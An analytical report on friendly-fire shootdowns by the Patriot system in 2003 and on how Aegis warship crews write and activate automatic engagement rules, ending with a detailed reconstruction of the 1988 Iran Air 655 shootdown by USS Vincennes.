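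Both sets of accounts could be true. If the battery that shot down the Tornado was in the ballistic-missile automatic mode that Hawley describes in the April shootdown, and that mode did not cover anti-radiation missiles, its crew would still have had to approve the shot. No public document confirms that the battery was set this way. The account that the crew launched the missile is better supported, because it comes from the two official inquiries, and the summary of the British one describes a decision that the crew had time to make.

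### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

A day or two after the Tornado was lost, a US Air Force F-16 attacked a Patriot battery. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* dates the attack to 24 March, while FlightGlobal gives 25 March. The F-16 was about 30 miles south of Najaf when the battery's radar locked on to it, tracking it closely enough to guide a missile. The Los Angeles Times describes the lock as preparation for firing.

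The pilot responded with a HARM, an American anti-radiation missile and the kind of weapon the crew in Kuwait had feared from the enemy. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, the missile wrecked the radar but hurt no one.

The Air Force insisted that the pilot had not known the radar was American, and the Defense Science Board also described the attack as a case of mistaken identity. Trench Art quotes another F-16 pilot as saying that Patriots had been "locking us up on a regular basis" and that the Army now had one fewer radar to do it with. It also quotes Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote a history of the air war, as saying that pilots responded to such locks by releasing chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvring hard, and asking airborne radar controllers to have the Patriot crew break the lock. These remarks show how little some pilots trusted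 Patriot, but they are not evidence that the pilot who attacked the radar knew what he was shooting at.

In this incident the F-16 pilot decided to fire, and he was wrong about whose radar it was. The published accounts do not establish the battery's engagement mode. The battery did not fire, so the incident is not evidence of whether automatic mode would have caused another shootdown. A better transponder on the F-16 would not have told the pilot whose radar it was. He needed to know where friendly batteries were and which radar was tracking him, and the battery's crew needed to know that an American aircraft was overhead.

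### Warnings before the F/A-18 was lost

On 2 April, Patriot interceptors destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he and another F/A-18 were returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that he had listed avoiding American Patriots among his top concerns in his last e-mail home. At first it was not clear whether Iraqi or American fire had brought him down. CBS News carried Central Command's first public statement that a Patriot was probably responsible.

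The Army had already seen false missile tracks on Patriot displays. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes several cases. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had been with the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, soldiers in the battalion's operations centre were watching an apparent incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

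False tracks kept appearing, and the battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon. The company's trainer could not reproduce the fault, so crews could not practise recognising it. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the war, but the Army had not told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, complained that nobody had warned the aircrews either.

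The Tornado's loss also did not immediately change how the battalion saw the problem. Riggs writes that the battalion's Echo Battery first heard that the dead airmen were to blame. Commanders did respond by putting launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look at each target before the system could fire.

### The night of 2 April

Central Command released a summary of its investigation in December 2004. As The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts it, one Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion's information and coordination central, where the staff also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the aircraft, made the same mistake, and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The operators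 became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The battalion's command centre then gave the order that led to the launch of two interceptors.

Agreement between the two batteries and the command centre was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each radar shows a false missile one time in a hundred. Two radars would make the same mistake about one time in ten thousand if their errors were unrelated, but almost one time in a hundred if interference or a fault in their shared software could affect both. The crews treated the second report as independent confirmation, although the false tracks of the previous weeks had given them reason to suspect a common fault.

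Echo was the battery closer to the front. Riggs's unnamed sources told him that its display showed a highly credible missile symbol, unlike any of the earlier false tracks, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position. The operators could have called up further data to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before they did. The crew's display then indicated that they had destroyed a ballistic missile, and they celebrated.

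Riggs also describes a second near miss that night. White's companion was still flying when its symbol changed from an unknown target to a ballistic missile on the display of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they had more time than Echo and held their fire while they examined the flight data. The next day, Echo's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with battalion headquarters. The crew had the authority to shoot but no longer trusted the system, and did nothing. Sources told Riggs that those tracks were probably friendly aircraft too.

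These two cases rest on anonymous accounts, but they suggest that a crew that doubted the display and had time to check it could stop a mistaken engagement, even against orders. The Echo crew of 3 April held its fire although it was cut off from headquarters, like the battery that shot down the Tornado, so isolation alone does not explain the loss of the Tornado.

### From standby to ready

In Hawley's account of White's death, the tactical director, the officer running the battle at the battalion, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He wanted the batteries to be prepared, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the system was already tracking a target it had classified as one. Only the launchers' standby status was preventing a shot. When Echo's crew carried out the order, the system engaged the target with the first available launcher. Hawley thinks the director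 either did not know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure.

A director who wanted to prepare without firing would have had to turn off automatic mode before readying the launchers. The operator override time, a delay that lets the crew veto a shot, might not have helped. If the software of 2003 still worked as the Army's 1987 manual describes, the countdown could have run out while the launchers were on standby, and the system would then have fired as soon as one became ready. The public accounts of White's death do not give the override time setting.

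Central Command's summary supports part of Hawley's version. The Washington Post paraphrased the order as one to launch two missiles, but NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reformatted copy of an NBC report, quotes the original wording, in which the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and two interceptors followed. Riggs, writing ten months earlier, had also heard that the order was to bring Echo's launchers up, and that it began a sequence leading to an automated launch. The three accounts therefore agree that someone at battalion headquarters ordered a change in the launchers' status, and Hawley and Riggs add that the computer then launched the interceptors.

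The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. According to the summary, the command centre's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they wanted to shoot and raised the launchers for that purpose. If so, people decided to fire on the basis of a false track, and automatic mode only removed a step. In Hawley's version, nobody made that decision on the night. The launch followed from the earlier choice to leave the batteries in automatic mode and rely on launcher status to prevent firing. Hawley, who worked on the Army's later study of the shootdowns, describes the mechanism in more detail and explains why the order took the form it did, but he was not there and wrote many years afterwards. The summary was written closer to the event and rests on a formal investigation. The public evidence does not settle what the director intended.

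Central Command also found that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", but gave no further detail. The violation may have been the director's failure to take the batteries out of automatic mode first, or something else, such as a missing authorisation.

The accounts also disagree about the track. Hawley wrote in 2017 that electromagnetic interference between radars had created a ballistic missile track where there was no object. In that account, the interceptor reached the area, switched on its own seeker and found White's F/A-18. Central Command concluded that the batteries had mistaken the aircraft itself for a missile. Hawley had also described the event in 2007 as the misclassification of an F/A-18.

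Riggs's account fits misclassification slightly better than interference. He reports that the command centre's display showed one ballistic missile and one unknown target, as it might have if the computer had mislabelled one of two aircraft. The later change in the other aircraft's symbol also supports this explanation. However, the displays were showing other friendly aircraft in the region, and Riggs describes many false tracks, so interference remains possible. A false track would require fixing the radar or its software, while a misclassified aircraft would require better criteria or a check on the target's speed.

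### The dispute over a reprimand

Hawley reports that an Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director. By his account, the board faulted the director for not terminating the engagement after launch, although there was enough evidence by then to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision by an outcome that nobody could have known at the time, and argued that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

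The timing supports him. According to NBC News Clone, Navy officials told White's father that White had radioed that he saw two launches, and that the interceptors reached him in less than 10 seconds. That was the time White had to evade, and he may not have seen the launches immediately, but it suggests a short flight. In that time, the director would have had to realise that the target was not a missile, and he or Echo's crew would have had to abort the engagement. The director had just seen two batteries confirm a missile, so he had little reason to question the identification.

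Alpha Battery's officers questioned the same kind of symbol, which could be cited in support of the opposing view, but they did so before launching and had more time. Their example is a reason to check a track before raising the launchers, and gives little evidence of whether anyone could have recalled the interceptors afterwards. If the director deserved criticism, the order itself is a stronger reason for it than the director's conduct in the seconds that followed, especially as Central Command found that the battery had reached launch status in breach of procedure.

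The reprimand does not appear to have gone ahead, and White's father did not want anyone punished. When the summary came out, a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". She said the report had taken more than 20 months because General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of its findings, but she did not know the review's result. Neither Hawley nor the Post explains who turned down the recommendation or why.

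An Army board, quoted by Hawley, also found that Patriot was "too lethal" to entrust to "crews trained to such a limited standard". That finding is hard to reconcile with placing much of the blame on one officer who misjudged how the system would respond to his order.

### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board set up a task force on Patriot in August 2003, and the task force finished its work in June 2004. It examined both shootdowns and the F-16's attack, and heard from Army and Air Force investigators, Central Command, Raytheon and IFF specialists. The task force warned that each incident involved a complex chain of failures and that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes". It therefore named three shortfalls without ranking them or dividing the blame among them.

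The first shortfall was that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly. Training exercises had exposed the same weakness many times, and the task force wrote that it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. With some 60 batteries and tens of thousands of coalition flights, even a rare failure was likely to affect someone. This shortfall clearly applies to the Tornado, but its role in White's death is less certain because the press accounts of Central Command's summary contain nothing about his transponder. Patriot also might not have treated an IFF query as relevant to a track it had already classified as ballistic.

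The second was poor shared awareness. The data links between Patriot, Aegis and the AWACS radar aircraft were not good enough, nor were the methods for matching their tracks of the same object, though commanders tended to assume that both worked. The task force wrote that a battery could be "very much alone". Even its link to its battalion, the closest it had, was sometimes weak. This shortfall appeared in all three incidents. The Tornado's battery lacked a data link, and the F-16 pilot did not know that the radar was friendly. In White's case the batteries could talk to their headquarters, but all of them relied on the same mistaken picture. They needed information from outside Patriot, because better communication within the battalion would only have spread the error faster.

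The third was Patriot's operating philosophy, together with its protocols, displays and software. The protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The task force accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but in this war a few enemy missiles flew among very many friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator involvement and control. That would have directly addressed the standby-to-ready failure, since a separate command to engage would have shown whether the director meant to fire. It would have done less by itself about the misidentification of the Tornado, because that crew apparently decided to launch. They needed better grounds for doubting the symbol on their display.

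### What remains secret

Only a short summary of the task force's report is public. The full report and the reports of the Army boards of inquiry are classified, and the boards' reports are known mainly through phrases Hawley quotes. Central Command published only a summary of its findings on White's death, and the summary does not explain why the batteries mistook his aircraft for a missile. Outsiders therefore cannot check the engagement mode of the battery that shot down the Tornado, the exact classification criteria, or which procedure the battalion broke on 2 April.

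Releasing the files might not answer every question because, according to Riggs, none of the electronic data recorders in White's case was working. Investigators therefore had to reconstruct the engagement largely without a record of what the operators had seen. The soldiers had complained for some time that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce.

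## How Aegis crews set rules for automatic firing

The crew of an Aegis warship writes many of its own engagement rules before deploying, and the captain decides when to switch them on. Patriot crews in 2003, by contrast, relied mostly on rules that the system's designers had written years earlier.

The US Navy developed Aegis to protect its aircraft carriers from large raids by Soviet bombers and warships armed with anti-ship missiles. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, a former destroyer captain who later ran the Aegis missile defence programme, says in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that failed live firings in the 1960s helped persuade the Navy that its older weapons could not cope. The cruiser USS Ticonderoga took the first Aegis system to sea in 1983, and about 90 American ships carried it around 2021, by Druggan's count.

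### The computers and the people

*Fire Control Systems*, part of an older Navy training manual, divides Aegis into nine elements, three of which matter most here. The SPY-1 radar searches in all directions and tracks many objects at once. Command and Decision, the central computer, combines data from the radar and other sensors into one track for each object and applies the crew's rules to each track. The Weapons Control System calculates when to launch a missile and where it should meet the target. An operator normally chooses the weapon, according to *The shield of the fleet*, a Navy article (Watermolen, 2025).

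The crew supervises these computers from the combat information centre. Young (1992), in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*, lists its stations, including a tactical action officer, a missile system supervisor and a radar system controller. The tactical action officer directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. In *Army of None*, Scharre reports that Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, put the whole watch at ten or twelve people. During an attack, the crew may also be controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off small boats.

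### What a doctrine statement contains

A doctrine statement may include conditions on a track's speed, altitude, bearing, range and identity. If a track meets all of them, the computer carries out the action the crew has chosen, which can range from an on-screen alert to a missile launch. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for ships' manuals, describes the function as a way to "adjust and select automated system reactions to threats".

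Besides weapons doctrine, Druggan mentions doctrine for display and for identification. A mistake in one kind could carry over into another. Suppose an identification statement labels every silent track from a certain direction as hostile, and a weapons statement engages hostile tracks within 30 km. The ship would fire on a mislabelled friendly aircraft within that range, even if the crew had drafted the weapons statement carefully.

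Statements can also overlap. If any one of ten statements is enough to start an engagement, the ship will fire at every track that meets at least one. Adding an eleventh can only widen the set of targets, unless it is written to exclude some. Galluch told Scharre that he tested how his statements overlapped before grouping them into a package.

### From manual firing to Auto-Special

*Army of None* describes four engagement settings. At Dahlgren, Galluch's sailors demonstrated each against a simulated target, and the table gives the times Scharre observed. A firing solution is the calculation of how to hit the target.

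| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do to fire | Time to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Leaves the engagement to the crew | Work out the firing solution and press the button | Well under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | Produces part of the firing solution | Make the final decision and fire | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action before launch | Not reported |
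| Auto-Special | Fires at tracks that meet the statement | Nothing, though the crew can intervene | A few heartbeats |

In this account, Auto SM is a semi-automatic mode despite its name, because a person must still act before the missile leaves. Druggan describes the settings a little differently. He says that in plain "auto" the system does everything up to pushing the button and "in some cases can push the button" as well, and that the crew can choose separately whether to keep a person in the final step. The two men may have had different weapons or software versions in mind. Either way, to establish whether a person approved a shot, an investigator would need to know not only that the ship was in auto but also the text of the active statement and the setting for the final step.

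ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on autonomous weapons, groups Aegis with Patriot and Phalanx as systems that can engage targets without a human firing each shot. This is true of Aegis only in Auto-Special and perhaps in some uses of auto.

A captain can also use different settings for different threats. In Scharre's example, the captain uses Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning. The computer could misidentify an aircraft as a missile and fire without approval, which is also a risk with Patriot's apparently separate setting for ballistic missiles.

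The demonstration also suggests when Auto-Special is worth that risk. Against the sea-skimming missile in the earlier example, which flew at 300 metres a second, the crew had about 60 seconds to classify, identify and decide. That is just enough time for one manual engagement, or perhaps two in a row in Semi-Auto. Against a missile flying at 800 metres a second, the crew had 13 seconds, which may be too short even for Semi-Auto. Real engagements would probably take longer than those at Dahlgren, where the sailors knew a target was coming and didn't have to work out whose it was. Galluch thought manual control worked well against one or two threats, but not against many missiles arriving from different angles while the crew was busy with other tasks.

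### Who switches a statement on

Months before a deployment, the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis meet as a doctrine review board. They study the mission, the region and the likely threats, and recommend doctrine statements to the captain, who approves them. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may therefore carry different rules from one bound for the western Pacific. The crew prepares some statements for when it has time to examine each track, and others for saturation attacks. Galluch grouped the statements for a saturation attack so that one button would activate them all.

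Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, or delegate that authority to the tactical action officer in written orders. Druggan stresses that the captain remains accountable for any weapon that leaves the ship, whatever the setting. Galluch had 18 years' experience when he took command of the destroyer USS Ramage. By contrast, according to *Army of None*, a 22-year-old second lieutenant made the decision in the first Patriot shootdown of 2003.

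Galluch said he was comfortable spending months in the Gulf with no weapons doctrine active, as long as he had tested it and could switch it on within seconds. CSIS quotes Druggan as saying crews use their automated tools daily. These statements are compatible because Druggan was also talking about display and identification doctrine, which a ship can run without being ready to fire.

The crew also has a physical safeguard, a key-operated switch that Scharre calls the Fire Inhibit Switch. When the key is out or turned to red, no voltage can reach the weapons, whatever command the computer sends. Turning the key to green allows the weapons to fire. During the demonstration, the tactical action officer left the key at red even after the crew had activated Auto-Special. On Galluch's order he turned it to green, the simulated missiles launched almost at once, and he turned it back to red.

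Scharre took this as a sign that the crew did not trust the automation. It does show caution, but a key used this way works much like the launcher standby that Patriot commanders relied on in April 2003. In the manual setting, turning the key only makes a launch possible, but with Auto-Special active and an eligible track on the screen, it launches a missile. An officer who forgot which statements were active could fire when he meant only to prepare, as Hawley thinks Patriot's tactical director did. The mistake is less likely aboard ship because the officer with the key works alongside the people watching the track. The Patriot order went from a battalion headquarters to a separate battery.

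Unlike approving a target, turning the key allows the computer to fire at every track that meets an active statement, even one that appeared a second earlier and that nobody has examined.

### Stopping an engagement

The crew can stop further launches by turning the key back to red, but this also disables the ship's other weapons. In a large raid, a captain who did this because of one doubtful track would leave the ship unable to shoot at the real missiles.

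The crew can abort a missile after launch. Galluch had his sailors do this after an Auto-Special launch. They pressed a button, and a few seconds later the simulated missile disappeared from the radar because it had been destroyed in flight.

The crew has more time to abort when the target is farther away. An interceptor averaging 900 metres a second, the speed used in the earlier example, needs about 33 seconds to reach a target 30 km away but less than 6 seconds to reach one at 5 km. If the crew takes 5 seconds to notice a mistake and the abort takes another 3, they can save only the more distant aircraft.

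### An example of a statement

Suppose a destroyer expects sea-skimming missiles from a hostile coast to its east. Its crew writes a statement that applies Auto-Special to any track meeting all the conditions below. The values are illustrative.

| Condition | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed | At least 250 m/s |
| Altitude | Below 100 m |
| Bearing from the ship | Between 030° and 150° |
| Range | Less than 30 km |
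| Course | Will pass within 2 km of the ship |
| IFF | No valid reply in any mode |
| Identity | Not labelled friendly |

The course condition requires a small calculation:

miss distance = range × sin(angle between the track's course and the line to the ship).

A track 30 km from the ship and heading 3° off the direct line to it would pass about 1.6 km away and meet the condition. At 6° off, it would pass about 3.1 km away, too far to meet it.

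These conditions exclude most harmless aircraft, often for more than one reason. An airliner at cruising height is far too high, even if its transponder has failed. When landing, it drops below 100 metres in roughly the last 2 km before the runway, but by then it is too slow, at perhaps 70 metres a second. A helicopter may be low enough but is also too slow. Scharre argues that under well-crafted doctrine the system should not have fired on Iran Air 655 either, since the airliner was answering IFF on a commercial route when the crew of USS Vincennes shot it down.

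A friendly fighter could still meet every condition. For example, one might be returning from a strike on the hostile coast at 260 metres a second, flying at a height of 80 metres to avoid enemy radar. Gunfire has destroyed its transponder, and its route back to its carrier passes almost directly over the destroyer. If no one has labelled the track friendly, Aegis will fire even though no part of the system has malfunctioned. A friendly cruise missile without a transponder could also qualify. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea, though people approved that shot.

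The crew could require several unanswered IFF queries before firing. If a working transponder misses 5% of queries at random, it will miss three in a row only about once in 8,000 times. This rule would protect aircraft from brief interruptions, but it wouldn't protect an aircraft whose transponder has no power and so can't reply.

The crew could protect the damaged fighter by excluding a corridor of bearings for returning aircraft from automatic firing, if the pilot could stay in the corridor. This would put the ship in more danger, because firing at a missile arriving along those bearings would then need a person's approval.

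Small changes to the values can have large effects. If the crew lowered the minimum speed to 50 metres a second to catch slow attack drones, the speed condition would no longer exclude helicopters or landing airliners. Those on a course that matched the rule would then need a working transponder or a correct identity label to avoid being fired on.

### Mistakes made when writing the rule

With Auto-Special, the captain uses judgment when approving and activating the rule, often long before anyone knows which track will meet its criteria. *Army of None* treats this as the main difference from Patriot. In Scharre's view, Aegis automation reflects the intentions of the ship's captain, while Patriot's reflected those of its designers and testers, which its operators might not have understood.

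The contrast is fair but slightly overstated. Patriot crews could restrict firing in particular blocks of airspace, and McCarthy argues that they could have entered narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles in 2003. Aegis crews did not write the software that turns radar echoes into tracks, and even a carefully drafted statement will select the wrong target if the computer gets the altitude wrong. The clearer difference is that the Navy expects its crews to adapt the rules to each deployment and gives them months to do so.

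Drafting rules in advance lets several experienced people examine them without a missile approaching, and a captain can reject them. But the drafters cannot see the tracks that the rules will later apply to. A person watching a damaged fighter approach might remember that friendly aircraft were returning from a strike. An error in a rule also affects every track that meets its conditions until somebody notices the mistake.

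When an Aegis ship reaches a new area, its crew runs the radar and the statements with the weapons disabled, to see whether ordinary traffic would trigger a shot. This can reveal a badly drafted rule, but it can't show that a rule is safe. Suppose 3,000 friendly aircraft pass during the test and none meets the statement. If *p* is the chance that a friendly aircraft meets it, the highest value consistent with that result at 95% confidence comes from

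(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.001, or one aircraft in a thousand. Scharre reports that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the opening phase of the 2003 war. If a quarter of that number came within reach of ships using the statement, about ten could meet it. The calculation also assumes that wartime flights resemble peacetime ones, which is doubtful, since few aircraft come home with battle damage in peacetime. Scharre himself warns that such tests show only how doctrine behaves in a peacetime environment.

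Hawley told Scharre that Aegis crews also have the advantage of using their system every day at sea, so they keep learning how well they are doing. He thought deployed Patriot crews mostly monitored their screens. This supports the view that Aegis crews will draft and supervise rules more skilfully than Patriot crews, though it is only one expert's judgment.

### What the Navy learned in the Red Sea in 2016

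American warships came under missile fire in the Red Sea in October 2016. Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* quotes the Navy's centre for surface warfare tactics as saying that, until then, the Navy's understanding of how local conditions affect its systems had come from computer simulations and firing exercises off Virginia and Southern California. After the attacks, the centre updated the doctrines for Aegis and its radar to allow for effects that nobody had observed during a live missile engagement.

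Temperature, humidity and wind change how radar waves travel. Across 20 live-fire exercises that Filipoff cites, the range at which the SPY-1 radar formed a firm track varied by a factor of three to four. If the radar tracked a missile only from 10 km instead of 30, the example statement's 30 km limit would give the ship no extra time, and a missile at 800 metres a second would arrive in under 13 seconds. In other conditions, the bending of radar waves can create false contacts or make a target seem to change direction, which would distort the calculation of its course. Filipoff asks whether the Navy has tailored its statements to the Baltic, the Mediterranean and the South China Sea.

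The revision shows that the Navy changes its doctrine after combat, but not that any ship fired automatically in 2016, since doctrine also governs how the radar and displays behave. Engineers at Dahlgren continue this kind of review. They work with operators to record the right data and use it to diagnose problems in the fleet, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships and their combat systems.

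### What the test reports leave out

DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, which covers fiscal year 2025, does not publicly assess how well current versions of Aegis perform in combat. The finding for one recent version is classified. DOT&E had too little data to assess the others, and it expects to issue further classified reports after tests that end in 2027 and 2028. The public report does not discuss doctrine statements or engagement modes, so it does not show how often a statement selects the wrong track or how quickly crews abort a mistaken shot.

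In March 2025, tracking exercises with the cruiser USS Chosin revealed problems both in Aegis and in the network through which ships share radar data. When ships share tracks, one ship's error could meet the conditions another ship has set for automatic firing. DOT&E had also earlier reported a successful demonstration of a scheme that automatically coordinated engagements among several ships.

DOT&E also found continuing hardware and software problems in the radar and the Aegis displays. Because the displays are separate from the Command and Decision computer, a display might freeze while the computer kept working. With Auto-Special active and the key at green, the ship could then keep firing at tracks that the crew could no longer see properly. The tactical action officer could still turn the key to red, but would have to make that decision without a reliable picture.

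## Iran Air 655 and other mistaken shootdowns that people approved

The deadliest mistaken shootdown made with Aegis was approved by a person, not triggered by an automatic rule. On 3 July 1988, in the southern Persian Gulf, Captain Will Rogers of the cruiser USS Vincennes authorised firing two missiles at what his crew had told him was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 climbing away from Bandar Abbas on its scheduled flight to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died.

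Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American investigation, had the ship's surviving data tapes, an advantage that the investigators of the Patriot losses lacked. His report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares what Aegis recorded with what the crew remembered, and the two differ on almost every important point.

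### A gunfight beneath an air route

American warships were in the Gulf to escort tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake and killed 37 sailors, and commanders afterwards received clearer authority to fire first. By July 1988 Rogers had read warnings of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend. He knew that Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. Standing orders required crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

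At about 06:15 Greenwich time on 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired near the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser headed for them at high speed with the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery, asked for permission to shoot, and opened fire at 06:43. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* makes it seem that the cruiser fired as soon as the boats threatened the helicopter. In Fogarty's timeline, about 28 minutes passed between the gunboats' fire and the cruiser's.

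The fight was still going on when the airliner took off. At 06:50 a round jammed in the ship's forward gun, and the crew turned the ship sharply at 30 knots to aim the rear gun. The turn knocked books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, where other crew members were trying to identify the airliner.

### From take-off to launch

The table follows the airliner from its first appearance on the radar. Distances are in nautical miles (1.85 km each). Code 6760 was the Airbus transponder's reply in Mode 3, the air traffic control format.

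| Time | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or done by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, replying with code 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor has looked at the airline timetable |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots | The supervisor announces a military transponder code and a possible F-14 |
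| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the regional commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Rogers holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Rogers hears that the aircraft is descending and speeding up |
| 06:54:05 | Inside 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The first missile leaves; operators later recall altitudes of 6,000 to 8,000 feet |
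| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet, 383 knots | The first missile hits |

The Airbus climbed throughout, stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, and never sent any code but its civilian one.

At about 06:51 one officer jumped up and told Rogers and his air-warfare adviser that the track might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the remark, but nobody pursued it. The regional commander had approved the engagement on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he relied on the ship's reports, which he could not check.

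### The firing mode

People approved the launch that shot down Iran Air 655, although writers often cite it as an example of a weapon firing automatically. The published report does not name the Aegis setting, because the Pentagon blacked out the first item under combat systems doctrine. But the tapes recorded the buttons that the crew pressed, and these show that the crew approved the launch.

No missile launched when Rogers turned the key. The anti-air warfare coordinator, who assigned weapons from his console, had already pressed "engage" several times, and each time the computer had prompted him to select a weapon. Three seconds after Rogers turned the key, the coordinator selected the Standard missile. The missile system supervisor had pressed the button for a guidance radar more than 20 times without getting one. He pressed it again and this time got one. He asked the coordinator to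 confirm the order aloud, then pressed "firing authorize" at 06:54:19. The first missile launched three seconds later.

The launch came 17 seconds after the firing key was turned and required three people to act. Auto-Special, the Aegis setting that fires without further approval, launches a missile almost immediately if the key is turned while an eligible track is on the screen. So either Auto-Special was not active that morning or the airliner did not meet its conditions. In both cases, people decided to fire and carried out the launch manually.

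According to Fogarty, one of the ship's two close-in guns was in an automatic anti-air mode, but "hold fire" was on and the gun played no part in the shootdown. That mode may have encouraged the confusion.

These figures give some support to Scharre's argument that a well-drafted automatic rule would have spared the airliner. Flight 655 was flying at about 197 metres a second, at some 4,000 metres, and answering in Mode 3, so it would not have met the speed, altitude and IFF conditions of the illustrative rule in the previous section. But that rule is for sea-skimming missiles. Under a rule to engage any track labelled F-14 within 20 miles, an automatic system would have shot down the airliner about a minute and a half earlier, without waiting for more evidence as Rogers did.

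### How an airliner became an F-14

The first error arose from the remote control indicator, a separate device at the identification supervisor's console for querying transponders manually. It displayed replies from within a range of distances, or window, set by the operator. The supervisor placed the window over Bandar Abbas as the Airbus left and kept the aircraft's track selected for almost 90 seconds. The track's symbol moved towards the ship, but the window stayed over Bandar Abbas.

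A reply from any aircraft at the airfield could therefore appear to belong to the airliner. The supervisor saw code 1100 in Mode 2, a military format, and the ship's intelligence linked that code to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground had probably sent the code.

Ordinarily the ship could not have picked up signals from such an aircraft. An antenna 20 metres up can reach a target 5 metres high at about 28 km, by the horizon formula in the first section, and the airfield was some 87 km away. On 3 July, however, the air over the Gulf formed ducts, layers that trap radio waves near the surface and carry them far beyond the normal horizon.

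The main Aegis computer avoided this error because it matched every reply to a numbered track, and it never associated Mode 2 with the airliner. The crew therefore had access to both correct and incorrect information. The incorrect identification came first over the internal voice circuit. An operator then labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen, which made it look as if the system had identified the aircraft.

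Flight 655 was scheduled to leave Bandar Abbas at 06:20 but left at 06:47, which made it harder to identify from the timetable. The next civilian departure was more than two hours away, and on each of the two previous days an F-14 had begun a patrol at around 07:00. An aircraft taking off at 06:47 might reasonably have been the delayed airliner or an F-14. But a crew that noticed that the 06:20 flight had not yet appeared would have had good reason to suspect that this was it.

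### Scenario fulfilment

The reported descent is harder to explain, because no instrument recorded one. The reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the air picture up to date. He called out falling altitudes whenever there was a gap on the voice circuit, and by the end he was yelling, although the readout at his own station should have shown the aircraft climbing.

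Fogarty asked the Navy for medical advice, and a psychiatrist and a physiologist came to Bahrain after the hearing closed. They proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress who is convinced of what is happening unknowingly distorts new information to fit that belief. The coordinator had heard that the track was an F-14. The aircraft was flying towards the ship and ignoring warnings, and an attacking fighter would be expected to descend.

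This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the event and would fit almost any error that matched what the crew expected. Fogarty also suggested simpler possibilities. The coordinator may have swapped the figures for range and altitude on his readout, or he may have called out only the range, which was falling, and others may have taken it for altitude. Neither mistake requires a theory about the mind rejecting evidence, though the expectation of an attack would still help explain why no one who heard the report found it odd.

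Several operators later testified that they remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and one said he could not get the figure out of his mind. The figure comes from the aircraft's fall, when it passed through 7,800 feet about 33 seconds after the missile hit it. The ship's message to headquarters that afternoon listed the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, with a speed of 445 knots.

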